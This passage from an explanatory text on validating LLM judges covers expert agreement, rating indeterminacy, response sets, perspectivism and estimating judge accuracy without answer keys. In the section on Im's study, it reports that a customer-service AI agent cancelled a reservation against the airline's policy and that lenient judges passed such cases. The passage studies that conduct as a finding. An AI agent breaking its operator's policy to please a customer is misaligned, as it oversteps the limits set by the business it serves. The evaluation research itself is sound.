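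A stable overall score can also hide unstable verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1, an older model, compare two systems' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run with identical settings. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. That instability is acceptable for choosing between the two systems but not for acting on individual verdicts.

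High agreement is least informative when the cases that matter are rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) studies grammar tests in which a model has to favour the acceptable one of two nearly identical sentences. Native speakers check that the intended sentence is the better one, and the paper examines whether LLMs could do this instead. In 19 of 348 English pairs, at most half of about 20 raters had chosen the intended sentence. The check is supposed to find these pairs.

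When three LLMs chose between the sentences, they agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, more often than panels of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the bad pairs, while one person found 47% on average. An LLM that approved every pair would agree with the majority about 95% of the time and find no bad pairs. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 19 bad pairs. The gap was smaller on a larger French dataset, where the LLMs found 38% to 46% of the bad pairs and one person found 50%.

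The LLMs' mistakes also affected what the test measured. Tang and Qu ran ten smaller language models on the English and French pairs. Among the pairs that people considered sound, the models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on those an LLM checker had rejected than on those it had accepted. Removing everything the checker rejected raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of pairs at random. A test author who relied on the checker's high agreement would therefore produce a test that overstates how well language models perform.

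In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with the researchers on whether the description was faithful in 102 of 105 responses. The judge had called every response faithful, so it missed all three that the researchers considered inaccurate, and its kappa on this sample is zero.

The errors can also cluster in hard cases rather than rare ones. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), the judge GLM-5.3 was right on 96.7% of items overall but only 62.3% of those classed as ambiguous. The ambiguous items accounted for 106 of its 121 errors. A team is more likely to need a judge's help with ambiguous items than with obvious ones.

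### A consistent judge with the wrong standard

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studies AI agents that handle customer service for a simulated airline and shop. In one conversation, an agent cancels a reservation at the customer's request, even though the airline's policy doesn't allow it. The benchmark fails the agent because the final database is wrong. An LLM judge reads the transcript, in which the conversation is polite and appears successful, and passes the agent.

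The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, assessed each of 2,160 conversations twice and gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of them, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2%. It passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark failed, and these made up nearly all the disagreements.

These figures alone don't show which of the two was wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdicts. After weighting to represent all the conversations, the benchmark matched their final labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly 81.8% of the time, and the judge matched them 58.4% of the time. The benchmark is clearly better, but it isn't a ground truth, so 56.2% is not the judge's accuracy.

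The sample included 11 cases in which the agent had changed the database when it should not have. The judge passed all 11, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed six. When Im gave Sol the company's policy document, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the humans had found correct in every respect. Eleven cases are too few for precise rates, but the stronger judge with more information was too harsh instead of too lenient.

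Agreement with people was least useful on the question of whether the agent had complied with the policy. A rule that always answers "compliant" agreed with the human labels 68.8% of the time, more often than the benchmark, the original judge with or without the policy, or a simple check of whether the agent had changed the database when it should have. Im declines to rank the evaluators on this question, which is sensible given that the two people's kappa was only 0.31, even after they had met to agree on a definition.

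### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge may do well on the questions used to validate it and badly on harder ones. Krumdick and colleagues had each judge model answer the questions before they examined its verdicts on other models' answers. Judges that had no correct reference solution agreed closely with the experts only on questions they had answered correctly. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its kappa with the experts for choosing the correct answer from a pair fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it could not answer.

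Reference solutions written by experts largely fixed the problem. A small model with an expert's solution could judge better than GPT-4o without one. But judges also follow bad references. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.69 with an expert's solution, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. If an expert's solution contains a mistake, the judge is likely to repeat it, and so are human graders who rely on the same solution. Their agreement would then be high because they share the mistake. Krumdick and colleagues had their solutions verified to guard against this. In the part of the MT-Bench benchmark they used, 15 of the 40 original reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

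A judge's explanation does little to help spot these failures. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for testing judges in several languages, reports that when judges' verdicts contradicted the human labels, 65.8% of their explanations still supported those verdicts. A reader who checked only whether the explanation supported the verdict would have accepted most of these verdicts.

The judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old. Today's models can answer far more questions, so they should fail in this way less often. Astra, for example, could solve nearly all of the physics problems that Chandra and colleagues collected. But a new model may still be unreliable at judging answers to the questions it gets wrong. Krumdick and colleagues propose that a judge has to know what is correct to recognise it, and this would apply to a model of any age. To test whether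 the pattern persists, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with current judges and questions that those judges get wrong.

### When expert agreement is good evidence

Expert agreement is arguably still the best evidence available. People's judgements exposed most of these failures, which neither a judge's consistency nor a plausible explanation would have revealed. Im needed human labels to show that the judge was too lenient, Tang and Qu needed native speakers to find the bad sentence pairs, and the physicists corrected their own solutions.

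The reply seems right, but it supports experts' considered judgement more than their first-pass labels. Chandra's specialists found their errors only because a model's different answer led them to look again. The weight agreement deserves depends on the experts, the question they were asked and the cases they saw.

Agreement works best when the experts are clearly more accurate than the judge. If experts are right 98% of the time and an independent judge 70%, they will agree on 69.2% of yes-or-no items, which is close to the judge's true accuracy. If the experts are right 90% of the time and the judge 95%, they will agree on 86%, so the judge looks less accurate than the experts even though it is more accurate. Expert agreement is therefore more useful for rejecting bad judges than for choosing among very good ones. The experts' mistakes should also be independent of the judge's, which is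 doubtful if the judge learned from their labels or if both used the same reference solution.

Agreement with experts can also mislead when the experts judged something other than what users of the verdicts care about, or lacked the information to judge it. Im's annotators saw the company's policy and the database changes, so they could tell whether a request had been handled correctly or only politely. People who rated only how satisfying the conversation was might have agreed with the lenient judge.

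Finally, the test cases should resemble those the judge will face, and researchers should report results separately for each kind of verdict. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, does this well. Its judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, applies narrowly worded criteria, and human graders assessed 290 of its decisions without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with the graders in 89.9% of the cases where they reached a consensus, with a kappa of 0.75. The graders confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes and 10 of 17 fails. Someone comparing agents' overall scores can probably rely on this judge, but someone investigating the safety failures the judge reports should expect about four in ten to be false alarms.

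As models improve, fewer experts will be clearly more accurate than the model judges they check. A typical problem in Chandra's collection would take a world expert up to a day, and some of the specialists' first solutions were wrong. A team that wanted to use Astra to grade such calculations would learn more from having the specialists work through each disagreement, and a few of the answers everyone agreed on, than from measuring how often Astra and the specialists agreed.

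## What if several ratings of the same item are reasonable?

The specialists who rechecked their physics solutions could settle each disagreement because every problem had one right answer. But when people revisit a disagreement about whether a comment is toxic or a peer review is helpful, they may conclude that both answers were reasonable. This is called rating indeterminacy, and when it occurs, it is no longer obvious what a judge should match.

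Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, argue that an item can have several reasonable ratings because the instruction is ambiguous or vague. An instruction is ambiguous if it leaves out information that raters need to choose one interpretation. In their example, raters must say whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read it as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch rater may know the word as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. An instruction is vague if it doesn't say where to draw the line. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "tall", which has a single meaning but no exact height at which it begins to apply.

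Ambiguity and vagueness call for different remedies. Telling raters who William is and who is speaking would probably settle the Cheesehead question, but more facts about a man who is 180 cm tall won't settle whether he is tall, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Many criteria need both remedies. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a team that decides it means emotional harm must still decide how much distress counts.

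Indeterminacy is also different from disagreement between raters. Suppose 100 people rate two comments as toxic or not toxic. For the first comment, 50 people are sure it is toxic and 50 are sure it isn't. For the second, all 100 think either answer is defensible, and each picks one at random. Both comments get a split of about 50–50, although nobody disagrees about the second one. If all 100 people instead gave the second commenter the benefit of the doubt, they would all answer "not toxic" and the ratings would not show the indeterminacy.

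Ordinary ratings therefore don't record whether a rater also considers other ratings reasonable, which an organiser would want to know. When the Thai bar examiners marked answers that omitted the decisive section of the statute, their marks showed that they disagreed, but not whether the strict examiner also considered the lenient reading of the regulation reasonable.

### Accepting any reasonable answer

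One way to handle indeterminate items is to accept every reasonable answer as correct. Guerdan and colleagues (2024) define an item's valid response set as all the answers that are correct under at least one reasonable interpretation of the instructions. For the Cheesehead item, the set contains both "yes" and "no". A judge is right if its answer is in the set, whereas a gold label allows only one answer. Scoring against gold labels therefore understates a judge's performance, and in simulated data the understatement grew with the share of indeterminate items.

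Finding the valid response set for every item takes a lot of work, so the framework also includes ways to estimate a range for the judge's true score. Suppose a judge matches the gold label on 70 of 100 yes-or-no items, and a check of a random sample suggests that about 20 of the 100 are indeterminate. At most 20 of the judge's 30 mismatches can be on those items, so its true score is between 70% and 90%. If the team also knows which items may be indeterminate, and only 12 of the mismatches are among them, the range narrows to 70–82%.

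Counting any reasonable rating as correct is a fair way to avoid blaming a judge for a defensible answer, but it is very lenient. A judge that tossed a coin whenever two ratings were reasonable would get full marks on all of those items. A website that used this judge to moderate comments might delete one comment and leave up an identical one.

### Forced choices and response sets

A later paper by the same group, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), takes account of how many people find each answer reasonable. It compares forced-choice ratings, where the rater must pick one option, with response sets, where the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply. A question about toxicity has three possible response sets: only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both.

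The two kinds of rating are related by the equation

O = Fθ

Here θ (theta) lists the share of raters who hold each response set, and O lists the share who pick each option when forced to choose. F is a table of probabilities that describes how raters get from a response set to a single answer. If *f* is the probability that someone who finds both answers reasonable picks "toxic", F looks like this:

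| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks "toxic" | 1 | 0 | *f* |
| Picks "not toxic" | 0 | 1 | 1 − *f* |

Suppose 30% of raters find only "toxic" reasonable, 20% find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 50% find both reasonable. If people who find both reasonable always choose "not toxic", *f* is 0 and 30% of all raters report that the comment is toxic. Now suppose an LLM judge, run many times, gives the same three response sets in the same proportions. If it always chooses "toxic" when its response set contains both ratings, *f* is 1 and it reports "toxic" in 30% + 50% = 80% of runs. Forced choices make the judge look far harsher than people, although they differ only in which rating they choose when both are reasonable.

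A second judge could have the opposite problem. Suppose it marks just one rating as reasonable in each run, "toxic" in 30% of runs and "not toxic" in the other 70%.

| | Picks "toxic" when forced | Finds "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 80% |
| First judge | 80% | 80% |
| Second judge | 30% | 30% |

A standard validation would rank the second judge higher because its forced choices match people's exactly. But to remove any comment that most people could reasonably consider toxic, a website needs the first judge, because the second would leave this comment up.

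Collecting more forced choices can't fix this, because different views can produce the same answers. Even if we knew that people in doubt choose at random (*f* = 0.5), all three of these groups would report 30% toxic:

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Picks "toxic" when forced | Finds "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
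| Group 3 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 30% | 60% |

Guerdan and colleagues prove that θ can be recovered from forced choices only if the task is "fully specified", which means that raters are told what to do when several answers seem right. For example, a team could add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Each response set then has its own option, so the team can get θ directly from the forced choices.

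When a team already has a large set of forced choices, it can ask for both kinds of rating on a small part of the data. The useful quantity is β (beta), the share of people who picked "not toxic" but would also have accepted "toxic". Anyone who picked "toxic" presumably finds it reasonable, so

share who find "toxic" reasonable = share who picked "toxic" + β × share who picked "not toxic"

In the first example, 70% of people picked "not toxic", including the 50% who were in doubt. β is therefore 50/70, or about 0.71, and the formula correctly gives 0.30 + 0.71 × 0.70 = 0.80.

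Response sets can still miss reasonable answers, because raters can mark only answers that fit the interpretations they think of. An American who has never heard "cheesehead" used as a slur for Dutch people will mark only "no" for the Cheesehead item, even if the instructions ask for every reasonable answer.

### What the experiments found

Guerdan and colleagues tested the idea on two uses of a judge. In content filtering, a team suppresses an item if the share of raters who consider "toxic" a reasonable rating reaches some threshold, and a good judge leads to the same decisions as people's ratings would. In prevalence estimation, the team estimates the proportion of a system's outputs that reach the threshold, for instance to report how often attacks on a chatbot succeed. A good judge gives an estimate close to the one from people's ratings.

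The experiments tested nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. The researchers used various measures of agreement with people to pick the best judge, then checked how well each pick performed in the two uses. Judges picked by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those picked using response sets.

In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight judges that are now old, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first on the toxicity task when the researchers compared forced choices. Mistral Small came seventh, although it was the best judge when they used response sets. On a task about the fluency of summaries, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude Sonnet 3.5. That choice increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points. Forced choices did not always mislead,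 since Cohen's kappa selected the same judge as the prevalence measure on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

The judges differed greatly in how they handled doubt, with estimates of β on the fluency task ranging from 0.1 to 0.53. If every judge had resolved doubt as people do, forced choices would have distorted the rankings much less. With simulated judges, all the agreement measures performed similarly when judges and people resolved doubt in the same way.

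The researchers had only forced choices from existing datasets, so they simulated people's response sets by assuming different values of β within the range they had estimated for the judges. The experiments therefore show how much harm forced choices could do if people's doubts are like the judges', but not how much harm they do in practice. When the assumed β was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure, a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, did nearly as well as response sets. It compares the distribution of people's answers with the judge's and heavily penalises a judge for almost never giving an answer that many people give. Kappa and similar measures, which reduce people's answers to a single label, did worse even when β was small.

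The two uses are also defined in terms of response sets, which gives measures based on response sets an advantage. Guerdan and colleagues defend these definitions by arguing that whoever uses the judge should decide what happens to doubtful items. A children's website may want to remove them and a news archive to keep them, but a forced choice has already resolved the doubt however the raters happened to prefer. This argument is convincing for a judge that many teams will use for different purposes, but a team with one purpose and a settled policy could tell its raters what to do when in doubt and collect forced choices.

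The method's assumption that β is the same for all the items in a task seems doubtful. People who call a friendly greeting "not toxic" would hardly ever accept "toxic" as well, while people who say the same about a sarcastic insult often might. In the experiments, the practical shortcut still needed only 100 pairs of ratings to select judges almost as good as those selected with full response sets. But those experiments also used a single value of β for each task, so a test with real response sets from people would be more convincing.

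Collecting response sets takes no more computing than collecting forced choices. With only two options, it may be easier for human raters because they don't have to struggle over which to pick, but with many options it could take longer. The method doesn't apply to continuous scales, such as a score from 1 to 100. It also needs several ratings for each item, since one to three are too few to show how opinion is divided, although clear instructions reduce the number needed. In the simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful as three on an underspecified one.

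### Perspectivism

Response sets are part of a wider movement in language technology research called perspectivism. Perspectivists keep variation in people's ratings as information, whereas researchers traditionally treated it as noise and removed it by voting or averaging. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold.

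The best evidence for keeping the variation is that it persists as more people rate an item. If raters differed only because of random slips, a clear favourite should emerge. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarises a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that found this persistent disagreement when people judged whether one sentence follows from another. According to Plank, the study found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

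People also differ on questions that look factual. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) mentions research in which people disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". It also describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. Perhaps people who were unsure answered differently when someone might be punished. If so, *f* depends on what raters think their answers are for, and forced choices collected for one purpose may be unreliable for another.

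Perspectivists differ in what they do with individual ratings. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, which keeps each person's ratings, from a strong form, which also uses the variation among them to train and evaluate models. In *Modeling and Evaluation for Perspectivist NLP*, Basile describes a proposal from one line of research never to aggregate human ratings.

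One common method is to compare a judge's answers with the whole distribution of people's answers. Suppose seven of ten people call a peer review helpful, and we run three judges many times on the same review.

| | Says "helpful" | Matches the majority? | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | Yes | 0 |
| Judge B | 100% | Yes | 0.6 |
| Judge C | 30% | No | 0.8 |

The distance here is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each option's share. For Judge B, it is 0.3 for "helpful" plus 0.3 for "not helpful", or 0.6. A majority vote gives the same result for both judges, although only Judge A reflects how divided people are.

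The choice of measure matters as much for distributions as for single labels. Some researchers use entropy to check whether a model is uncertain about the same items as people. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when the answers split evenly. Judges A and C have the same entropy, because a 70–30 split is as uncertain as a 30–70 split. A judge that reversed people's preferences on every item would therefore get a perfect score on this measure.

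A judge's scores can also match the distribution of people's ratings only because the judge is inconsistent. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that LLM judges' scores vary considerably between runs and, in the worst case, are almost arbitrary. If a judge rates a review as helpful in 70% of runs, the split may reflect what divides people, or the judge's answers may just be unstable. Asking for response sets helps to tell these apart, because a judge that detects two defensible answers should mark both in most runs.

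Another method is to predict each person's ratings separately. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report of a competition on learning from disagreement, scores these predictions by their average error rate. If a model predicts five people's yes-or-no ratings of an item and gets one wrong, its error rate on that item is 20%. This is a stricter test than matching a distribution. Suppose Ana finds a review helpful and Ben doesn't. A model that predicts the opposite rating for each gets the distribution right, one vote each way, but has an error rate of 100%.

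Modelling individual raters works least well for those who often disagree with others, the people it is most meant to include. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of models on a large collection of datasets. The models generally did better at predicting people who tended to agree with others. They were not significantly better at predicting people who had rated more items, so asking dissenters for more ratings may not solve the problem.

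Both methods usually start from forced choices, so they have the same problem that Guerdan and colleagues identified. A 50–50 distribution doesn't show whether people disagree or are all unsure. Predicting individuals helps only partly, because knowing that Ben will pick "not helpful" doesn't show whether he would also have accepted "helpful".

### Telling errors from opinions

One objection to keeping every rating is that it also keeps the mistakes. Raters who misread a comment or click at random add variation that a judge gains nothing by reproducing. Plank accepts that separating errors from meaningful variation is an important and largely overlooked problem. Some of the usual tools no longer work, because discarding raters who disagree with the others also discards sincere minority opinions.

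As alternatives, Fleisig and colleagues suggest including control items so clear that no reasonable person would disagree, and checking how long raters take and whether their answers to similar questions are consistent. These checks catch inattentive or dishonest raters. They are less likely to catch a careful rater who misunderstands one difficult item, and ratings vary most often on difficult items.

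Majority voting doesn't reliably remove errors either. If nine Americans and one Dutch person rate the Cheesehead comment, the vote removes the only rating based on knowledge of the slur. Fleisig and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse statistical bias, meaning distance from the average, with prejudice. The Dutch person's rating is far from the average, but that doesn't make it prejudiced or mistaken.

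Errors in people's ratings matter less for choosing between judges than for estimating how common toxic outputs are. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, the errors had little effect on which judge came out best under measures that used the whole distribution, because every judge was compared against the same faulty ratings. But they could badly distort estimates of the toxicity rate, especially when most of the errors went in the same direction.

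### Whose views count?

The distribution of ratings depends on who the raters are. With nine American raters and one Dutch rater, 10% might call the Cheesehead comment derogatory, and with five of each, 50% might. A judge that matches one panel's distribution won't match the other's. Crowdworkers are rarely a fair sample of the people a system will affect. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 survey which found that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, were younger and more often white than the American public.

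A demographically balanced panel helps only to some extent. Fleisig and colleagues review studies of hate speech in which gender and education did little to predict people's ratings, but race and opinions on whether toxic content online is a problem mattered. A panel could match the population on age and gender and still contain too many people who consider online abuse trivial.

Even data from a perfect sample of the population wouldn't show how much each opinion should count. People targeted by a slur, for example, may understand it better than others and have more to lose from a wrong decision. Jury learning makes the choice of weights explicit. As Guerdan and colleagues describe it, a model predicts how each individual would rate an item, and the evaluator then sets weights for combining the predictions.

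This is a real difficulty for perspectivism, but it hardly justifies going back to gold labels. A majority vote also weights people, giving one vote to everyone who happened to be recruited and none to anyone else. Keeping the separate ratings at least lets a later user with different priorities reweight them.

### Decisions still need a threshold

A moderator must either delete a comment or leave it up, and a distribution of opinions doesn't determine which. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that models typically still produce one output, and that the field has few ways to judge that output except by comparing it with an aggregated label. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, which can affect the result more than the choice of judge does.

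The decision also depends on which label the threshold applies to. In the earlier example, 80% of people find "toxic" reasonable and 70% find "not toxic" reasonable. A rule that deletes comments if at least half of people find "toxic" reasonable would delete this one, while a rule that keeps comments if at least half find "not toxic" reasonable would keep it. Both rules use the same ratings and the same 50% threshold, but they differ on whether to delete a comment when both labels meet it.

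This is a reason to aggregate the ratings eventually, but they can be kept separate until someone has to make a decision. The website's owners can then choose a rule that suits their purpose and change it later without collecting new ratings. They can also check whether a judge would make the same decisions as people under several rules. A judge that does well only at a threshold of 50% may be a poor choice for owners who haven't yet decided how cautious to be.

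## Can judges be assessed from their agreement with one another alone?

Most of the methods so far depend on people's ratings, but some need only the judges' verdicts. These methods estimate each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree with one another. They can work well when the judges make unrelated mistakes, but if the judges share mistakes, as language models often do, they can rank the worst judges first.

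### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose three judges mark criticisms of scientific papers as correct or incorrect, and nobody knows which criticisms are correct. We assume that each judge is right more than half the time and is as likely to be wrong about a correct criticism as about an incorrect one. We also assume conditional independence, which here means that when one judge is wrong about a criticism, the others are no more or less likely than usual to be wrong about it.

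The formula for a judge's agreement with experts also works for two judges with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂:

agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

Now let *r* = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that *r* is 0 for a judge who tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect one. Substituting this into the formula and multiplying out gives

2 × agreement − 1 = *r*₁ × *r*₂

Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns.

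| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges 1 and 2 | 0.74 | *r*₁*r*₂ = 0.48 |
| Judges 1 and 3 | 0.66 | *r*₁*r*₃ = 0.32 |
| Judges 2 and 3 | 0.62 | *r*₂*r*₃ = 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives *r*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so *r*₁ is 0.8. Then *r*₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and *r*₃ = 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. We can therefore calculate the accuracies, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, without using the correct answers.

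Two judges would not have been enough, because an agreement of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 but also 1.0 and 0.74. The assumption that the judges beat chance is also necessary. Without it, *r*₁ could equally be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Judges with those accuracies would agree with each other exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

The method also needs many items. With 100 criticisms, the agreement between Judges 2 and 3 could easily come out by chance at 0.55 instead of 0.62. Judge 1's estimated accuracy would then be 112%.

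### Two judges with the same mistakes

Now suppose that Judges 1 and 2 always give the same verdict, perhaps because they are the same model under two names, and that Judge 3 is independent of them. All three are right 70% of the time. Judges 1 and 2 each agree with Judge 3 on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of items. The three products are 1, 0.16 and 0.16, so *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 and *r*₃ is 0.16. The estimated accuracies are 100%, 100% and 58%.

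Judge 3 looks worst only because it disagrees with the other two. It could be the best of the three, since the judges would agree just as often if the identical judges were right 60% of the time and Judge 3 were right 90% of the time.

| | Judges 1 and 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from agreement | 100% | 58% |
| Possible truth | 70% | 70% |
| Another possible truth | 60% | 90% |

Judges don't have to be identical for this to happen. If Judges 1 and 2 agree on 82% of items, instead of the 58% expected from two independent judges with 70% accuracy, the estimated accuracies are 90% for Judges 1 and 2 and 60% for Judge 3.

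### Methods from medicine

Doctors faced this problem long before language models, because many diseases have no error-free test. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patients' true condition. Their method is still the usual starting point for combining several people's labels.

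One method estimates judges' error rates from their verdicts alone. It starts with a guess at the true answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and calculates each judge's error rates as if those guesses were right. It then uses the error rates to weight each judge's verdict and make better guesses, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

The weights can matter a lot. Suppose the three judges' accuracies have settled at 90%, 80% and 70%, and correct and incorrect criticisms are equally common. If the two best judges call a criticism correct and the weakest disagrees, the probability that it is correct is 94%. If the two weaker judges call it correct and the best one disagrees, the probability is only 51%. A majority vote would call the criticism correct in both cases, without distinguishing between them.

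Dawid and Skene's model also drops the assumption that errors are equally likely in both directions. This is more realistic, since a cautious judge may reject many correct criticisms and accept few incorrect ones. (*Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* keeps the assumption but reports that, in 1,200 simulated datasets, its estimates seemed robust even when raters erred more in one direction.) However, dropping the assumption means there is more to estimate. For yes-or-no verdicts, Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count two error rates for each judge, plus the true share of "yes" items.

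| Judges | Unknowns | Independent facts in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Three judges are therefore the minimum, but their verdicts don't provide enough information to test the assumptions as well. With four, researchers can check whether the verdicts fit the pattern that independent errors would produce. Walter and Irwig warn that this test may miss real problems, and that a poor fit can have causes other than dependent errors.

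Their main example shows why such a test would be useful. Three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. By the model's estimates, the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of true cases, and the second reader also raised the most false alarms. Walter and Irwig point out that the second reader may be less accurate or may use different criteria, but that shared errors between the other two would produce the same results. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The estimates are also imprecise because only about 5% of the men had the condition. The standard errors for the share of cases missed are 11 to 17 percentage points.

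Larger rating scales need far more data. In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, which meant estimating 60 error rates.

In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) found a method that needs only two judges, here diagnostic tests, instead of three. It requires two groups of people, with the disease more common in one than in the other, and each test must have the same error rates in both groups. The second group adds three facts but only one unknown, which brings the totals to six facts and six unknowns.

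They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux and the newer Tine, in 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium in Missouri. The model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second had the disease. It also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Laboratory cultures had confirmed tuberculosis in 362 patients in the sanatorium study, and among these the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

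Hui and Walter consider independent errors a reasonable assumption when two tests work in unrelated ways, like an X-ray and a blood test. But the Mantoux and Tine tests both rely on a skin reaction, so both could miss a patient whose skin doesn't react. The culture results, which came from outside the two tests, are therefore the best reason to trust the estimates of missed cases. The equations also have a second solution, in which the healthy and ill people are swapped. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the standard test is of some practical use.

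A team could try the same approach with two LLM judges and the outputs of a weak system and a strong one. But it would be harder to defend the assumption that each judge has the same error rates on both systems, because the strong system's mistakes are probably subtler and easier for both judges to miss.

### Ranking systems instead of measuring judges

Often a team only wants to know which of several AI systems is best, which requires less information than measuring their accuracy. How much less depends on the rating scale. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that when judges score answers as right or wrong, their scores can reveal the true ranking even if the judges are weak. A judge that makes the same kinds of errors for every system will still pass the better systems more often, as long as it is more likely to pass right answers than wrong ones. With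 three or more score levels, the ranking can be impossible to recover, even with unlimited data.

An example shows what goes wrong. A judge scores two systems' answers from 1 to 3.

| | Scores 1 | Scores 2 | Scores 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady system | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 |
| Erratic system | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.00 |

If the judge gives 2 points to a quarter of the answers that deserve 3 and is otherwise right, the erratic system is really better, with a true average of 2.13 against 2.07. If the judge instead gives 2 points to a quarter of the answers that deserve 1, the steady system is better, with 1.93 against 1.87. We can't tell from the scores which kind of mistake the judge makes. Vossler and colleagues recommend stating one's beliefs about the judge and checking whether the ranking stays the same when those beliefs change.

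Many evaluations ask judges which of two answers is better instead of asking for scores. In *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024) had three models at a time evaluate one another to find the worst. They reasoned that an expert and a knowledgeable person can both recognise a novice. But two novices with the same misconceptions might also pick out the expert as the worst.

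Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, presented a more general method at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Each system *i* has an unknown quality *s*ᵢ, and each judge *k* has an unknown discrimination γₖ (gamma), which measures how sharply the judge responds to differences in quality:

probability that judge *k* prefers system *i* to system *j* = σ(γₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

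Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), which turns any number into a probability. If one system is better by 1 point, a judge with a γ of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, while a judge with a γ of 0.1 prefers it only 52% of the time. The method finds the values of *s* and γ that best fit all the comparisons. A judge whose choices look random gets a γ near zero and hardly affects the ranking.

Treating such judges as equals biases the results as well as adding noise. In simulations, a standard model that ignored the differences between judges became more misleading with more data, because its margins of error shrank around the wrong values.

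Xu and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. With ten LLM judges, the weighted ranking of 20 systems correlated at 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted ranking. The systems, all now very old, ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and systems that unequal are easy to rank roughly correctly. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, as most people at the time would have expected, but its lead over the runner-up was only 0.003 points, far less than the margin of error of about 0.2 on each score.

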